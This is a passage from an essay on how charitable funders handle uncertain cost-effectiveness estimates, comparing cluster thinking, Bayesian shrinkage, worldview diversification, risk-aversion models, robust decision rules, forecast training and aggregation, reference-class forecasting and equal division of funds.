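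GiveWell expected this reanalysis to change its estimate for the dispensers by very roughly 5% to 10%. The overcount of users that later led GiveWell to end the grant was a much larger error. A simulation would have shown this risk only if someone had entered a wide enough range for the number of users.

Some evidence for probabilistic methods comes from simulation. Naguib (2023), in *The Funder's Meta-Problem*, simulated a funder that repeatedly chooses programmes and can pay to re-evaluate them. Funders that updated probabilities and chose carefully when to re-evaluate did substantially more good than those that relied on a single study. The result supports continuing to learn about programmes after funding them, but the simulation includes only the kinds of error that its programmer thought of.

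### Limiting the weight of any one argument

Karnofsky proposed a less formal remedy, cluster thinking, in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). Sequence thinking means putting one's best guesses into a single model and accepting its conclusion. Cluster thinking means considering several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and giving more weight to the conclusions of the more reliable ones.

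He compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might make space colonisation more likely. Someone using sequence thinking might halve the vaccine estimate twice, and then cut the space estimate in successive steps by 95% for its speculative inputs, 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% because experts prefer the vaccine charity and another 95% because such charities have a worse record. This leaves a quarter of the vaccine estimate and 1/8,000 of the space estimate. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high as the vaccine charity's, which is easy to achieve by assuming enough future people.

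With cluster thinking, the space calculation counts as one weak point in that charity's favour. The vaccine charity ranks higher because it has several points in its favour that are more reliable. Karnofsky calls limiting the weight of an uncertain argument "sandboxing". An uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is ten times as promising.

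This protects donors from tiny probabilities and missing factors because it limits the damage one wrong or omitted step can do. Karnofsky adds the example of a drunk person who calculates that jumping from a height would be a good idea. He argues that this person should distrust the calculation, as well as any discount he works out while drunk, and stick to normal behaviour.

A drawback of cluster thinking is that it can treat enormous differences as minor. Karnofsky admits that it could give "this charity is better run" as much weight as "that charity's goal is 200 billion times as important". He also thinks most people stay too close to conventional opinion, and that the world needs more sequence thinking, which helps people find new ideas and lets others see which assumption they disagree with. He had at first dismissed several arguments that he later thought important, including some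 about threats to humanity's future. His solution was to use sequence thinking to explore a question and cluster thinking to make the final choice.

Karnofsky cites the success of forecasters who combine several models, but this supports cluster thinking less than it seems to. Suppose nine equally credible models imply that the space charity is worthless and a tenth implies that it is a million times better than the vaccine charity. The average of their estimates is that it is 100,000 times better. To get cluster thinking's answer, the donor has to count how many models favor each charity, or cap how much each model can contribute. The forecasting evidence supports combining predictions, but nobody has tested whether capping the influence of each argument leads to better grants.

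The result of the vote also depends on how the donor counts perspectives. Expert opinion and a charity's reputation may both rest on the same trial, so giving each a vote would count that trial twice.

Karnofsky had given a mathematical reason to look for independent evidence in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* (2011). As in his answer to the mugger, the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each estimate of value X has an error with a standard deviation of X. If K independent estimates agree, their average has an error variance of X²/K, and the shrinkage formula gives

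adjusted value = KX / (X² + K)

| Independent estimates | Adjusted value of a claim of 10 | Highest adjusted value that any claim can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 |

With very rough estimates, more evidence therefore helps a charity's case more than a bigger claim does. But four times as many independent estimates only double the maximum, and Karnofsky thought separate cost-effectiveness calculations were seldom independent, because they share data and simplifications. He preferred to check a charity's account in different ways, as an investigative journalist would.

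Carl Shulman, a researcher on threats to humanity, replied that a normal prior leads to an absurd conclusion, an objection he called the "Charity Doomsday Argument". Astronomers spent a few million dollars a year finding 90% of the asteroids big enough to cause an extinction like that of the dinosaurs. If humanity has an enormous future, that money did enormous good. A normal prior practically rules out a project that effective, so anyone who holds that prior should conclude that humanity has no great future, without looking at any evidence about it. Karnofsky agreed that a normal prior was unrealistic for lives saved, and suggested applying the method to the logarithm of lives saved instead.

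The philosopher Richard Chappell defends a similar middle course. He thinks many critics assume that people must either follow a formula or ignore numbers altogether, and so mistake a best guess for a claim of certainty. He compares a rough calculation in favour of theft to an apparent proof that 1 = 0, where a sensible reader can be sure there is a mistake before finding it.

Chappell is right that a number need not express certainty, but readers can still misunderstand it. A grant with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people will most likely save nobody, yet its expected value is ten lives, and a reader could take either zero or ten as the "best estimate". GiveWell aims for the average, which here is ten. Chappell also advises using good judgement, but does not settle whose judgement is good enough. Only a record of past decisions could show that.

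### Spreading money across worldviews

Coefficient Giving limits the influence of any one argument by dividing its budget among worldviews, by which it means sets of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. Its *Worldview Diversification* lists four. One favours measurable improvements in human health and income, another favours preventing global catastrophes, a third favours scientific and technological progress, and a fourth gives weight to animals.

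Part of the case for dividing money between causes holds even for a funder who maximises expected value. Suppose the funder has $100 million. The first $50 million spent on one cause does 10 units of good per dollar, but the next $50 million does only 2, while spending it on a second cause would do 4. Giving everything to the first cause does 600 million units of good, and dividing the money equally does 700 million. If the first cause's later projects did 5 units per dollar instead, giving it everything would be better, at 750 million.

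Coefficient Giving divides its money among worldviews according to how credible each seems overall. Its main reason is philosophical. It doubts that any common scale can compare the suffering of animals, the welfare of people now alive and the survival of humanity. Even if one worldview implies that its projects are a million times better than all the others, it still gets only its share, which protects the rest of the budget if that estimate is wrong. Coefficient Giving accepts that this approach is guaranteed not to maximise the good by any single standard.

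The policy doesn't correct the estimates within each worldview. A funder that gives a quarter of its money to preventing catastrophes still has to decide which project reduces the risk most. Coefficient Giving has no formula for setting the shares, so much of the judgement that went into individual numbers now goes into dividing the budget. It recommends the approach for large funders but thinks a small donor can reasonably support one area.

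No result could show that a particular split of funding among worldviews was right, because the worldviews disagree about what counts as success. Coefficient Giving claims practical benefits that could be tested, such as being able to move money quickly when its views change, but it reports no tests of them.

### Changing attitudes to risk and moral weights

The research organisation Rethink Priorities includes these disagreements in the model. Its *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* distinguishes three attitudes: a wish to avoid the worst outcomes, a wish to avoid making no difference or doing harm, and a dislike of acting on unknown probabilities. These can lead to opposite choices. Someone who wants above all to avoid human extinction has an extra reason to fund work against it, while someone who wants to be confident that her own donation helps has a reason not to.

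A small change in a donor's attitude to risk can change the recommended cause. Someone who ranks options by expected value prefers a chance of saving 1,000 people to saving ten for certain if the chance is above 1%. If a donor instead requires at least 3% because she dislikes the risk of making no difference, then in one of the models she would reject every existential-risk project Rethink Priorities considered. Campaigns to free hens from cages did well under almost every attitude to risk that Rethink Priorities tested.

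The results also depend heavily on how long the researchers assume a project's benefits last. When they assumed that preventing a catastrophe would matter for 10,000 to 100,000 years, projects against existential risk had between five and about a hundred times the expected cost-effectiveness of the next best option. When they assumed 100 to 1,000 years, those projects were only about as cost-effective as the cage-free campaigns. A donor who carefully works out her attitude to risk can still get the wrong answer if this assumption is wrong.

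In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a fund that uses such a model to divide donations among global health, animal welfare and catastrophe prevention (Rethink Priorities 2026). The organization argues that people who compare causes without a model also rely on moral weights and guesses, but hide them, even from themselves. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* reports that the first round distributed more than $700,000.

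Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes how researchers simulate the results of each charitable fund thousands to millions of times, then score the funds under several worldviews, each with its own moral weights, attitude to risk and view of the distant future. Six methods for compromising between the worldviews each divide the budget, and their model takes a weighted average of the six results. It allocates money $2 million at a time and lowers a fund's score as the fund receives more.

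The model separates doubts that a plain expected-value calculation would combine. Helping a chicken that has a 50% chance of being able to suffer as much as a person has the same expected value as helping one that certainly suffers, but only half as much as a person does. A donor who is averse to making no difference will prefer the second option because its benefit, though smaller, is certain.

One of the sceptical settings discounts outcomes in the top 2.5% of a fund's distribution. All the value of the one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing extinction lies in that top 2.5%, so the setting would greatly reduce its score. Rethink Priorities admits that the 2.5% threshold is a judgement call and that a different one would give different results.

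Some of the inputs are rough too. A reader asked how Rethink Priorities had estimated the number of hens that a dollar given to the Humane League would help. The researchers had started with the charity's own figure of two hens per dollar, multiplied it by 6 to 15 because the campaigns had brought reforms forward, and cut the result by 70% because future money would probably achieve less. That gives 3.6 to 9 hens. They averaged this with an outside estimate of 2 to 44 to get about ten. Showing the working also helps to catch mistakes. The reader's question exposed a typing error in the published range, which Rethink Priorities corrected.

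More accurate hen counts would not determine where the money should go. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* says that beliefs about the moral weight of animals, attitudes to risk and views about unforeseeable effects matter at least as much as cost-effectiveness. A commenter on Rethink Priorities' launch announcement worried that half the research team had been strong advocates of animal welfare work and that none seemed to have a special interest in global health. Publishing the assumptions lets others check them for bias, but no later event will show which moral weights were correct.

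### Choosing without exact probabilities

A donor can also use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose she thinks that her $5,000 has between a one-in-ten-billion and a one-in-10^16 chance of preventing extinction and securing 10^14 lives. The expected value of her donation is then between 10,000 lives and a hundredth of a life. Under what philosophers call the maximality rule, she may choose any option unless another has a higher expected value for every probability in her range. She may therefore spend the money either on trying to prevent extinction or on saving one life for certain.

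This rule directly addresses overprecision, but it can make almost any choice permissible. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that the indirect effects of giving are so important and so hard to foresee that a donor who follows the rule need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. If she can't rule out that saving lives has bad effects centuries from now, some probabilities in her range will favour one charity and some the other. Those who find that conclusion absurd can narrow the range, but they need a reason to exclude the probabilities they dislike.

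Robust choice gives more guidance. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed methods for testing a plan against many possible futures instead of predicting the most likely one. Mogensen and Thorstad have examined a rule based on these methods, robust satisficing, which favours the option that does well enough in the widest range of futures. This rule would usually favour bednets over a donation that helps only if extinction is near and the donation prevents it.

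They discuss whether the rule relies on hidden probabilities and why anyone should settle for "well enough" when she could look for the best. To illustrate the first difficulty, suppose a long shot does well enough in one future and a safer project does so in two others, so the rule favors the safer project. If an analyst divides the long shot's future into three more detailed versions, the rule favors the long shot by three to two. To avoid this, she has to say how much each future should count, which is close to giving it a probability.

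Engineers use robust methods to plan for conditions such as an uncertain water supply, where they can at least simulate each plan. Nobody has shown that donors who use these methods do more good.

### Rules against harmful gambles

Many effective altruists recommend a firm rule against fraud, theft and other serious harms, instead of trying to calculate their expected value more accurately. Karnofsky holds that the case for the ends must be more reliable when the means are worse.

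The altruist who secretly uses customers' deposits shows why a rule can beat case-by-case judgement. He gains $1 billion if a venture succeeds and loses $18 billion if it fails. Suppose he judges twenty such ventures worthwhile and is right about fifteen. He gains $15 billion from those and loses $90 billion on the other five. A rule against all twenty would give up the $15 billion but avoid the $90 billion loss, leaving people $75 billion better off overall.

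Such a rule works even if no one can estimate how biased the person is. But it can forbid the rare harmful act that would have turned out well, and it can't help a donor choose between bednets and biosecurity, since neither violates anyone's rights. It also needs enforcement, since MacAskill's warning against naive calculations did not protect FTX's customers. Outside audits and separate accounts for customers' money can protect them even if the founder shows no restraint.

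### Training and combining forecasts

The remedies with the best evidence are more modest. In calibration training, people answer factual questions, state how confident they are, and see how often they were right. Muehlhauser reports that Hubbard Decision Research, which sells such training, has taught more than a thousand people and says 80% become perfectly calibrated on trivia questions within a few hours. The company also has a non-randomized controlled trial suggesting the skill carries over to real forecasts.

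The Good Judgment Project randomly gave some of its forecasters less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning, such as starting an estimate from how often similar events have happened. *Developing expert political judgment* reports that their Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than the untrained group's over four yearly tournaments. Most of the questions resolved within months, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about forecasts for 2100.

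If the same improvement carried over to Open Philanthropy's grant forecasts, their Brier score of 0.217 would fall to between 0.193 and 0.204. Most of the gain would have to come from better resolution, since the staff were already well calibrated.

Averaging several people's forecasts takes little effort and usually reduces error. In a 2001 review of 30 comparisons, the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong found that equally weighted averages had errors about 12.5% smaller than those of the typical forecast they combined. Averaging four forecasts halves the typical error if their errors are independent and equally large. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it removes only about a fifth, and averaging any number of such forecasts could remove no more than 29%. Ten GiveWell analysts who relied on the same survey of chlorine use would therefore have gained very little from averaging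 their estimates.

When forecasters give very different probabilities, the method of averaging them matters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later project, the two groups who disagreed about AI put the chance of existential catastrophe at 20% and 0.12%. The ordinary average of these figures is about 10%, while their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1.5%. Short-range tournaments can show which method works better for elections or wars, but few of their questions have probabilities small enough to show which works better for extinction.

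### Learning from finished projects and dividing money equally

Reference-class forecasting corrects for optimism by using the outcomes of similar projects. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg helped the British government adopt it for transport in 2004. Half of the past rail projects in the data had exceeded their budgets by at least 40%, and a fifth by at least 57%. A planner willing to accept a one-in-five chance of overspending would therefore add 57% to the estimate. For a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, this raised the basic estimate from £255 million to £400 million. With the promoters' own allowance, the estimate was £320 million.

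Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) tested the method on data from real projects and found that it predicted costs and completion times better than the usual techniques, including Monte Carlo simulation. Unlike Haber's percentile, the adjustment comes from recorded outcomes. It addresses overestimation and narrow ranges, and it can allow for problems nobody thought to include in the model, as long as they also affected past projects.

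Charity evaluators have few finished cases they can use to adjust their estimates. GiveWell later re-estimated the deaths averted by three large grants, and the results ranged from about a fifth of the number it had expected to 1.8 times that number. Three results that vary this much can't show how much to adjust the next estimate, though thirty might. Work to prevent extinction has no such finished cases, but donors could still compare a group's budget, hiring and deadlines with those of similar organisations.

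When estimates are poor, a simple rule can beat an optimised one. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared 14 methods of choosing an investment portfolio with dividing the money equally among the assets. Across seven sets of data, none of the methods consistently did better than equal division. The optimised portfolios put too much money into assets whose past returns had been high partly by luck. The standard optimising method would need about 250 years of monthly data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and about 500 years with 50.

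Charity evaluators have far less data than stock investors, so the warning applies to them. But investors bid up the price of promising shares, which narrows the differences in expected returns, and no market does the same for charities. Someone who divided $80,000 equally between guide dogs and trachoma surgery would train one dog and cure more than 2,000 people of blindness. Spending it all on surgery would cure more than 4,000. Equal division makes more sense for programmes that have passed the same screening and whose estimates are too close to tell apart, such as those GiveWell rates at eight and ten times the value of cash.
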